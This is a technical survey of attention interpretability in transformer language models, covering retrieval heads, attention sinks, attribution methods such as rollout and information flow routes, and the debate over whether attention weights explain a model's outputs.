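Retrieval heads copy a needed piece of text from far back in a long input. Wu and colleagues identified them in 2024 with a test that hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, irrelevant document (the haystack) and asks a question that the needle answers. A head performs a retrieval at a given step if its largest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle and the model then generates that same token. In symbols, for head $h$ at step $t$:

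$$r_h(t) = 1 \;\text{ if }\; j^* \in \text{needle and } \mathrm{token}(j^*) = \hat{y}_t, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j a^{h}_{tj}$$

and 0 otherwise, where $\hat{y}_t$ is the generated token. The head's retrieval score is the frequency of such steps, and, as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, a head counts as a retrieval head if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Usually fewer than 5 percent of heads do, according to *DySCO* (2026).

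*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes retrieval heads, which find a passage needed to answer a question, from induction heads, which need a repeated token nearby in the pattern. A single head can act as both, since an answer copied word for word contains repetition from its second token onwards.

Averages over many documents suggest a small, fixed set of retrieval heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) instead tested for retrieval heads at every generated token and found that the active heads keep changing.

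| Model | Heads active at an average step | Heads active at least once | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 | 672 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 | 768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 | 1,152 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 | 1,600 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the active heads change from token to token, but mostly within a stable group of about a tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues conclude that even a long fixed list misses most of the heads in use, but their numbers don't support that. They measure overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads in the two sets combined. The similarity between the active heads and the 20 heads that rank best on average is 0.35, and it falls to 0.1236 with the 100 best. But the combined set then contains at least 100 heads, so that similarity requires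 at least 12.4 shared heads per step, and only 13.0 are active on average. If both averages cover the same steps, the list of 100 contains about 95 percent of the active heads.

The test also penalizes heads that use a sink. A head with 0.5 of its weight on the first token and 0.4 on the correct needle token scores 0, even if nearly all of the head's output comes from the needle token.

In Mistral-7B, Oskin looked for heads of this kind without a question-answering task. Oskin used half of the novels to choose sixteen heads that attend to earlier copies of the current word, then used those heads to forecast the model's next token on the other half. The forecast copied whatever had followed the word at the place these heads attended to. It raised agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points over a word-statistics baseline, compared with at most 0.96 for rules that chose the earlier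 place from the text alone. Sometimes the heads attended to a passage about the same scene with no other words in common. For instance, from "said the" they attended to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Thirteen of the sixteen heads were the same whichever half Oskin used to choose them, and all thirteen were in layers 15 to 22. The result shows that the heads' attention carries information about the model's output. Oskin did not remove any of the heads, so it is still unknown whether the model depends on them.

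### The HeadVis case studies

The studies above each start with a behaviour and search for heads that show it. In May 2026, Anthropic instead chose a few heads and used HeadVis to look at everything they did across a broad sample of text. The heads came from Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model. Anthropic has not published its parameter count, so it may fall outside the mid-sized range.

Some of the heads performed a looser kind of induction. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction could not explain this, because "gleam" had not appeared earlier in the text. The head matched "gleam" to its rhyme, "dream", and copied the line break that followed "dream". Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Literal copying was more common in early layers, and these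 looser matches were more common in middle layers. A prefix-matching score does not detect the looser matches.

Research on how the model places line breaks had already identified an early-layer head that attends from each newline token to the previous one, which helps the model compute the width of the current line. In general text, when the tokenizer splits a long word, the same head also attends from the later piece to the earlier one, as from "ability" to "interpret". It does the same with years, attending from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer splits 1776. To check that these were distinct behaviours, the researchers took the head's queries, keys and outputs on its strongest examples and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for newlines, words and years.

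When the researchers tested the years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. They had seen no sign of this limit in the examples or in their QK attributions, which break an attention score into contributions from different properties of the two tokens. A few dozen examples can thus suggest a rule that is right for almost every case but has the wrong boundary. The researchers don't explain why the limit falls at 1986.

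A middle-layer head that had seemed to select the answer in multiple-choice questions was most active on other kinds of text, including dialogues and sentiment classification. In each text, it found relevant earlier content that the model was about to repeat. The head's vectors formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. The Anthropic researchers' best guess is that the head has a single general function that includes answering multiple-choice questions, but they say they are not fully convinced.

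The last head attended mostly between names of places and people, with no obvious rule. Its behavior was clearer in sentences written to test it. In a list of countries followed by "Europe", the head attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country. The researchers then generated 185 sentences, each claiming that five named cities were in one country when one of them was not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen about 20 percent of the time.

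The head's queries and keys show how this works. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point in the same direction to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its cities averages 0.17. After multiplication by the head's query and key matrices, it falls to −0.47, while the country's similarity to cities elsewhere is close to zero. The country's own cities therefore get low attention scores, and the softmax shifts the weight to the remaining city.

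In ordinary text the same head was much harder to interpret. One passage about a trip to Zambia mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian non-profit organisation, and later included the phrase "we've had a real laugh". The head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in that phrase with a weight of 0.87. A head in a previous layer had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written Zambian features (directions in the residual stream that stand for recognisable properties) into the stream at "a". The later head was responding to these features rather than to the word itself. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries the median weight was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention.

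A head's role on one task thus seldom describes what it does on general text. The line-width head also has unrelated behaviours, the answer-selection head seems to do something broader than its name suggests, and the odd-city result describes one part of a head that the researchers still don't understand as a whole. In a mid-sized model, a name like "induction head" therefore means only that the head scored high on one test. Oskin's count suggests that most of the head's attention on other text goes elsewhere.

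### Attention sinks

Sinks are by far the largest pattern in these maps. To compare models, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, count the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{(l,h)}_{i1} > \epsilon\right]$$

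In Llama 3.1 8B, 46 percent of heads met a threshold of 0.8 for attention to the first token, compared with 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model, both of which are far above the mid-sized range. The first token in the 8B model must therefore receive at least 37 percent (0.8 × 0.46) of all attention. Oskin's figure of 60 percent for Mistral-7B includes attention to sinks other than the first token. It is an average over layers, whose individual values range from about 35 percent to 84 percent.

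One explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to average some values. It can keep its output small by placing the weight on a position whose value vector is short. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to the opening token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the opening token the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream when it attends to the apostrophe and barely changes it otherwise.

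Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether the sum-to-1 rule causes sinks by training models of 152 million parameters with and without it. The standard version developed a sink from the fifth layer. A version that replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately and lets all of them be near zero, largely avoided the sink but learned more slowly. A third version kept the softmax, and therefore the rule, but rescaled each head's output to a standard size before the output matrix. It also suppressed the sink and learned faster than the standard model. So the rule makes a sink useful, but models can satisfy it without one.

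The sum-to-1 rule also doesn't explain why the sink is usually the first token. Li and colleagues trace this to the causal mask in Llama-2-7B. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while every later token gets an average of several value vectors. Averages vary less than single values (the mean of 16 independent values has a quarter of their standard deviation), so the first token's output is unusual. An MLP in an early layer amplifies the difference. One of its neurons responds strongly to the first token and writes into a few of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. The length of the first token's vector jumps at the layer where the sink appears, around layer 2.

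The normalisation step before the next attention block removes the extra length but leaves the token's residual vector pointing almost entirely along one dimension, whose entry is 263 times the average size. The token's key is therefore nearly the same in every text, and many heads produce queries that match it. The token with the longest residual vector can still have one of the shortest value vectors, because the value vector's length depends on how the head's value matrix transforms that one direction. In the Gemma head, the resulting value vector is short.

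Two interventions support this account. When Li and colleagues stopped the token at position 10 from attending to anything but itself, it became a new sink. It also became a sink when they left the mask unchanged and scaled up the difference between its attention output and the average output. Multiplying the output itself by the same factor did not create a sink, so a longer vector is not enough. Both interventions also created sinks in Llama-3-8B. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.89 on the first token in one early layer. Changing a single number in that token's stream eliminated the very large activations but only reduced the weight to 0.46, so about half of the sink in that layer must have another source.

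*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that full stops and newlines can attend so strongly to themselves that they resemble a first token. In Mistral-7B, Oskin measured vectors 614 times the median length at the first token and 712 times at the first newline, while vectors at later newlines were of ordinary length.

Barbero and colleagues ask what models gain from sinks, and propose that they act as a brake on mixing. Every attention block adds averages of other positions to each position, and over many layers the positions could become too similar to tell apart. The researchers bound how strongly a small change at position $i$ can affect position $j$ at the end of the model:

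$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{0}}\right\| \;\le\; C^{L}\!\!\sum_{\text{routes } i\to j}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L} \bar a^{\,l}$$

Here $\bar a^{\,l}$ is the attention weight on the route's link in layer $l$, summed over heads and with an allowance for the residual stream, and $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Putting weight on a sink leaves less for other links, which lowers the products. Larger models and longer training texts create more routes, so the theory predicts stronger sinks in both cases.

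The Llama 3.1 figures fit the prediction about size, though they cover only three models, which differ in many ways. The evidence on text length is better controlled. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Sinks were almost absent in the models trained on 128-token texts and much stronger in those trained on longer texts. They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model when the prompt lacked its opening token. That comparison is hard to interpret, because removing a sink can damage a model in other ways.

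Attention sinks form differently in different model designs. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the sink in GPT-2 small, an older model with 124 million parameters, depends on a constant the model adds to every query and on a learned vector for the first position. Setting the constant to zero reduced the average attention weight on the first position from 0.56 to 0.25. Llama models have neither component but still develop sinks, so a cause established in one model family may not apply to another.

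### Measuring what a position delivers

Attention sinks make raw attention weights a poor guide to how much each token contributes to a head's output. Suppose a head places a weight of 0.60 on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.05 on a name, whose value vector has length 4. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the name contributes one of length 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, which is more than three times as long even though the name has a twelfth of the weight.

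Norm-based scores make this correction for every cell of the map. They replace the weight with the length, or norm, of the vector that actually moves:

$$N_{ij} = \left\| a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \right\| = a_{ij}\,\left\| x_j W_{OV} \right\|$$

The calculation needs only the recorded weights, the residual stream as the head receives it, and the head's matrices. Sinks are usually fainter in the resulting map, and no one has to decide in advance which tokens count as sinks.

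However, the score measures a vector's length and ignores its direction. If two positions deliver vectors of length 0.20 that point in opposite directions, each gets a score of 0.20 even though the vectors cancel out. A long vector may also have no effect on the output because no later component uses its direction. The score covers only one head in one layer, so it misses information that arrived through other positions.

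### Following attention through several layers

In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which multiplies attention maps to include those indirect routes. It first averages the maps of all heads in a layer into one map, $\bar A^{l}$, and mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, to represent what each position keeps in its own residual stream. It then multiplies the layers together:

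$$\tilde A^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar A^{l} + I\right), \qquad R = \tilde A^{L}\,\tilde A^{L-1}\cdots \tilde A^{1}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input token $j$ reaches position $i$ at the top. Take two layers and three tokens. In layer 2, position 3 has averaged weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on positions 1, 2 and 3. In layer 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for position 2, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for position 3. After mixing with the identity, the layer 2 row becomes 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, and the layer 1 rows become 0.3 and 0.7 for position 2, and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75 for position 3. Position 1 always keeps a weight of 1 on itself. Token 1 then receives

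$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.3 + 0.55 \times 0.10 = 0.225$$

Token 1 has a weight of only 0.1 in the top layer's map. More than half of its rollout value comes through position 2, which attended to token 1 in the layer below.

Attention rollout still treats an attention weight as a measure of how much content moves between positions. It also assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally, regardless of the actual sizes of the two vectors. Averaging across heads hides specialised heads, because a weight of 0.9 in one head out of 32 adds less than 0.03 to the averaged map.

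In mid-sized models with strong sinks, the method nearly fails. The first position attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every other position gives it an average weight of 0.5 in each layer, at least a quarter of the remaining share moves to the first position per layer. After 32 layers, all other tokens together keep at most $0.75^{32}$, or about 0.0001. Using norm-based scores instead of weights, and rescaling the rows to sum to 1, reduces this problem but doesn't fix the method's other problems.

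Attention flow, from the same work, treats the mixed weights as the capacities of pipes. It asks how much could flow from position $i$ at the top down to input token $j$ if no pipe carries more than its capacity and nothing collects on the way. With two layers the answer has a simple form:

$$F_{ij} = \sum_{m} \min\!\left(\tilde a^{2}_{im},\; \tilde a^{1}_{mj}\right)$$

For token 1 in the example, this gives 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.45. With more layers, routes share links and the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. A route can carry only as much as its smallest link allows, so ten links of 0.5 in a row can carry 0.5, whereas rollout multiplies them to about 0.001. This makes attention flow less likely to lose distant tokens in deep models, but it can exaggerate them because it calculates each token's flow separately and can count the same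 capacity more than once. The flows for tokens 1, 2 and 3 in the example are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, which sum to 1.55 rather than 1. Attention flow uses the same averaged weights as rollout and also leaves out the value vectors.

Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, use the vectors themselves. The output of an attention block plus the residual stream is a sum $y = \sum_k z_k$. One term is the position's own stream, and the others are the vectors $a_{ij}x_jW_{OV}$ that each head brings from each position. The importance of a term depends on how much closer it brings the sum to $y$, measured by adding up absolute differences:

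$$p_k = \max\!\left(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z_k\|_1\right), \qquad \text{importance}_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}$$

Suppose the terms are (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1), so that $y$ = (4, 1). The first two are equally long by this measure, but their values of $p$ are 3 and 1 because the third term cancels part of the second. The third term's value is 0, so the importances are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The method starts from the final position, keeps the links above a chosen threshold, and repeats the calculation at the positions they lead to, with MLPs included as further terms. This produces a small graph for one prediction instead of a table for every head. It also accounts for the residual stream's actual size, which rollout has to assume.

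Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, identify two gaps in this method. Its scores have no sign, so a head that suppresses a candidate word can look the same as one that promotes it. The method compares each vector with the sum $y$, and a vector can make up a large part of that sum while lowering the candidate word's logit. The method also follows only the values a head copies and ignores what determined its attention weights. In the Haiku passage about Zambia, "chikumbuso" affected the later head through the key at "a". Information flow routes could attribute to "chikumbuso" any of its content that the later head copied from "a", but not its role in drawing the head's attention there.

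## Whether attention weights explain or predict an output

An attention weight sets how much of a position's value vector enters a head's output, so many researchers have treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for a model's answer. In 2019 several groups tested this by changing the weights and measuring the output again. The dispute that followed mixes two claims. The stronger claim is that high weights identify the words that produced the answer. The weaker is that attention weights can be used to predict something about the output, such as whether a summary includes a statement its source does not support.

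### The 2019 experiments

Most models in the dispute were small recurrent classifiers, which sort a text into a few categories. An encoder turns each word into a vector, a single attention layer averages the vectors with weights that sum to 1, and a final layer turns the average into a label. The usual encoder was a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). It reads the text once from each end and carries a running state, so each word's vector already contains information about other words.

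Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One measure they used was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by each measure, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges in the table cover the two labels of a task.

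| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

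Attention agrees with the gradients far better when the encoder processes each word separately (last column). Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the mismatch, because each of its output vectors blends many words, while the heat map shows that vector's weight on a single word. They also acknowledged that a long tail of irrelevant words adds noise to τ. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the mismatch, since on most tasks gradients and deletion agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

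Next they kept the encoder's vectors but shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even for texts in which one word had held a large weight. They also searched for adversarial maps, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste". An adversarial map highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Many adversarial maps came close to the largest possible difference from the original. For hospital records that the model labelled as diabetic, however, the output did depend on the weights, probably because a few words are nearly conclusive evidence of diabetes.

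Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer instead of rearranging the weights. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again, then repeated the test with a randomly chosen item instead. In models that attend over the sentences of a document, removing the top item nearly always affected the output at least as much as removing the random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. Even when the two items' weights differed by 0.4, removing either one often had nearly the same effect.

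They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In ten of the sixteen models whose encoder mixes words, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention on more than half of the documents. In all sixteen, gradients did better on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention did. The number of removals also depended on the encoder. Labels changed late with recurrent encoders, sooner with encoders that mix only a few neighbouring words, and sooner still with no encoder, where attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better.

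These removals test whether an item is necessary for the label, but a text can contain more evidence than the label requires. If three sentences in a question each show that it is about sport, removing any one of them leaves the label unchanged, even if the model uses all three.

### What a substitute map proves

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and had chosen new weights separately for each text. Weights chosen this way do not come from a trained model. An average IMDB review has 179 words, each with its own weight, and the classifier outputs a single number. Keeping that number fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes only two conditions on the 179 weights, so very different sets of weights can be expected to satisfy both.

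They ran several tests on the same kind of BiLSTM. In one, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value. This lowered F1 (an accuracy score with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01 on two news tasks, so shuffling the weights on those tasks could not show much about attention in general. In another, they trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The attention maps were quite stable on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, but varied a lot for records without diabetes, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive.

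Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained adversaries as complete models. Each adversary learned to match the original model's predictions $\hat y_b$ while moving its attention $\alpha_a$ away from the original attention $\alpha_b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the attention maps, and λ sets how much the KL term counts. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the maps after training using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69. On IMDB reviews, an adversary with an average divergence of 0.41 scored an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model. On the diabetes task, a divergence of 0.41 did not lower the F1, but a divergence of 0.65 cut it from 0.775 to 0.690. They concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably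 exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate. Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results also include an IMDB adversary with a divergence of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.905, so on that task a trained model can have almost entirely different attention and remain as accurate.

The final test used the attention weights in a simpler model that scores each word independently of its neighbours. The table shows F1 scores.

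| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

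The original weights helped the simpler, word-by-word model on every task. On SST and IMDB, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights. The learned weights therefore pick out informative words, but this does not prove that the BiLSTM relied on those words. The adversary's encoder can move information about "waste" to the position of "was", where its attention can use it. The word-by-word model has no such encoder, so the same weights make it focus on an uninformative word.

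Later experiments fit this account. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that an adversary lost much of its accuracy when it had to keep the original model's parameters, but not when the whole model could change during training. It also found that attention tracked the importance of the encoder's vectors better than that of the input words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained adversaries with clearly different attention maps for classification, but not for question answering or sentence inference.

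### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement came from the word "explanation", which can mean a plausible account, one that makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects what the model computed. Highlighting "waste" in a negative review is a plausible explanation however the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation of a mistake has to show its actual cause, even if that cause makes no sense to a person.

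Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations, and faithfulness by changing the model's inputs or internal values. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a second attention map is not a problem for someone who wants a plausible explanation. They thought their own adversarial models were a reason for caution for anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model links its input to its output. Jain and Wallace had also acknowledged that a text can support several sufficient explanations, in which case an adversarial map might show a second valid one.

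### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The numbers from 2019 do not carry over directly to a model like Llama-3.1-8B. A BiLSTM moves information between words before the attention layer runs, so shuffling the attention weights leaves that mixing intact. A standard transformer mixes positions only through attention, so shuffling the weights in every head would disturb far more of the computation. Shuffling them in one head out of 1,024 might change little, but that would be because the other heads and the residual stream still carry most of the information. The removal test also needs a new measure, because a language model selects from a whole vocabulary and, as Serrano and Smith pointed out, almost anything might change its top choice.

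The problem of mixed vectors carries over and gets worse with depth. A head in a late layer that attends to "waste" may be using information other than the word itself, as in the Haiku passage about Zambia.

Individual attention weights can be misleading about which positions affect the output. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a very small transformer, with two layers and about 500,000 parameters, to classify elliptic curves, a type of equation, from a sequence of 128 numbers. Konda then replaced the internal state at each position with the state at the same position for a curve of the other class, and measured how far the output moved towards that class. Position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034, although its weight in one first-layer head was below 0.01. Position 11 had the highest weight listed for that head, 0.101, but was not among the ten most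 important positions. The weights did correctly indicate that prime-numbered positions matter more than most others. The comparison lists the weights of only one head, so position 31 could have acted through other heads.

Attention can also look the same when the outcomes differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. When the model would otherwise have used the word with a probability of at least 0.8, the average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed. The average attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages could not distinguish success from failure, though a few heads may have behaved differently.

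### Different weights with the same output

A mathematical objection applies to transformers directly. Suppose three positions have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). With the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is

$$0.4\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(0.5,0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5)$$

The weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give the same result. So do 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which leave out the third position, and 0, 0 and 1, which leave out the other two. Later components receive only the average, so the differences between these sets of weights cannot affect them. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls such weights not identifiable, meaning that the head's output does not determine them.

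The example works because the third value is the average of the other two. Brunner and colleagues proved that alternatives always exist once a text is long enough. If the values have $d_v$ entries and a position can read $n$ positions, keeping the output fixed imposes at most $d_v$ conditions on the weights, and making them sum to 1 imposes one more. The weights can then vary in at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

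independent directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, where $d_v$ is 128, position 1,000 has at least 871 such directions. The weights also have to stay positive, but softmax weights start above zero, so a small enough step is always possible.

The proof does not establish how large that step can be. A weight of 0.0001 can fall by at most 0.0001 before it reaches zero, so in a head that places nearly all its weight on an attention sink, the alternatives may be very close to the original.

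To remove the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the example, adding any multiple of (1, 1, −2) to the weights leaves the output unchanged. Subtracting each set's component in that direction turns both (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). They applied the method to BERT-Base, an older encoder with about 110 million parameters and $d_v$ = 64. Raw and effective attention were identical in texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked sharply at the separator token that marks the end of a text segment. Effective attention did not, which suggests that the weight on that token contributed little, as at other sinks.

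Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposed a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) narrowed the objection by counting only alternatives that the head could produce from its own queries and keys. With the keys fixed, one query of 128 numbers determines all 1,000 scores in a row, so the head can vary them in at most 128 independent ways and could produce almost none of the alternatives in the proof.

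The argument limits what a difference between two weights can mean, but a recording still contains the weights the head used. In the example, moving 0.4 of the weight from the first two positions to the third has no effect, which a map alone cannot show. Norm-based scores do not solve the problem either, since they cannot show whether another combination would give the same sum.

### Raising attention to function words

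Dangal and Shakya carried the dispute over to language models in July 2026 with a direct intervention. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context across a sentence. If that happens through attention, then more attention to these function words should help prediction. They added a fixed bias δ to the score of every function word, in all heads and layers:

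$$a'_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(s_{ij} + \delta f_j\big), \qquad f_j = 1 \text{ for function words and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The test covered GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. With δ = 2, the average attention weight on function words five tokens back rose 16 percent in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24 percent in Llama-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

Prediction did not reliably improve. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT gained 2.8 percentage points at a distance of 15 tokens and lost 1.5 at 40, for a net effect of about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes the computation rather than causing it, and that function words help through the information stored at their positions.

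The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The researchers ran only two repetitions for each Llama model, with different random samples. The worst result for the 3B model came with a bias of 0.1, which multiplies a function word's odds against other words by only 1.1, so that result may be noise. The researchers also checked the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, while the distances that matter most for the relay idea are 40 to 90. They acknowledge that the sink could have absorbed the change there.

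The size of the shift is puzzling too. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. If function words together hold a share $P$ of a row, each of their weights should change by a factor of

$$\frac{7.4}{1 + 6.4\,P}$$

With $P$ = 0.3, the weights would rise by about 150 percent. A rise of only 16 to 24 percent would require function words to already hold roughly 80 percent of the attention, which is unlikely in models that place so much of it on the first token. The measurement may have included content words, since the starting values of 0.0113 and 0.0112 nearly match the paper's averages over all tokens at distance 5, which are 0.0113 and 0.0110. Content words lose weight as function words gain it, so if they were included, the true shift on function words was larger than reported. If instead the bias did not take full effect, the experiment tested a smaller shift than intended.

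A second experiment in the same study placed four invented names in a text and measured how often the model ranked the right one highest. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84 percent of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. Attention fell more steeply with distance in Llama, so a link between attention and retrieval would predict this result, although the paper presents it as the opposite of what attention would predict. Comparisons within each model are better evidence against such a link. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, Llama's success rate rose from 35.5 to 58.5 percent, while its average attention fell by about four fifths. That comparison is also flawed, because the spacing between the names changed along with the distance.

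The false peak in attention at a distance of 100 tokens, which came from the first token, appeared in OPT as well as the Llama model. In OPT, the weight at distance 100 was about 2.6 times the weight at distance 5.

### Attention as a predictor

Predicting an output from attention needs no claim about causes. It only requires that the weights differ consistently between cases. *Lookback Lens* (2024) uses them to detect contextual hallucinations, which are statements in an answer that the supplied document does not support. The method compares how much each head attends to the prompt and to the answer so far. If $\bar A_p$ is the head's average weight per prompt token and $\bar A_r$ its average weight per answer token already written, the lookback ratio is

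$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\bar A_p}{\bar A_p + \bar A_r}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of 0.5. Suppose a head puts a total of 0.4 of its attention on a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.6 on an answer of 20 tokens. The averages per token are 0.004 and 0.03, so the ratio is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.03), or about 0.12. The method averages each head's ratio over a span of the answer, and a linear classifier learns from these averages which heads matter and in which direction. The main experiments used a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 heads.

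The tests covered question answering and news summaries. The classifier did slightly better than one trained on the model's internal vectors, and clearly better than separate models that check whether a document implies a statement. Its lead over the vector-based classifier was larger on short windows of eight tokens. It also transferred better between tasks, although it did not always fit its own training data as closely. These results are good for such a small set of features, and they suggest that the balance of attention between prompt and answer holds information about whether the answer is supported, regardless of the text's subject.

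The same classifier can guide generation. The model writes several candidate continuations, the classifier scores their lookback ratios, and the system keeps the one least likely to be a hallucination.

A classifier of this kind has one coefficient per head, and a head in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. *LEMON* (2026) works on this problem, using attention maps to monitor new language models for misbehaviour without training on those models first.

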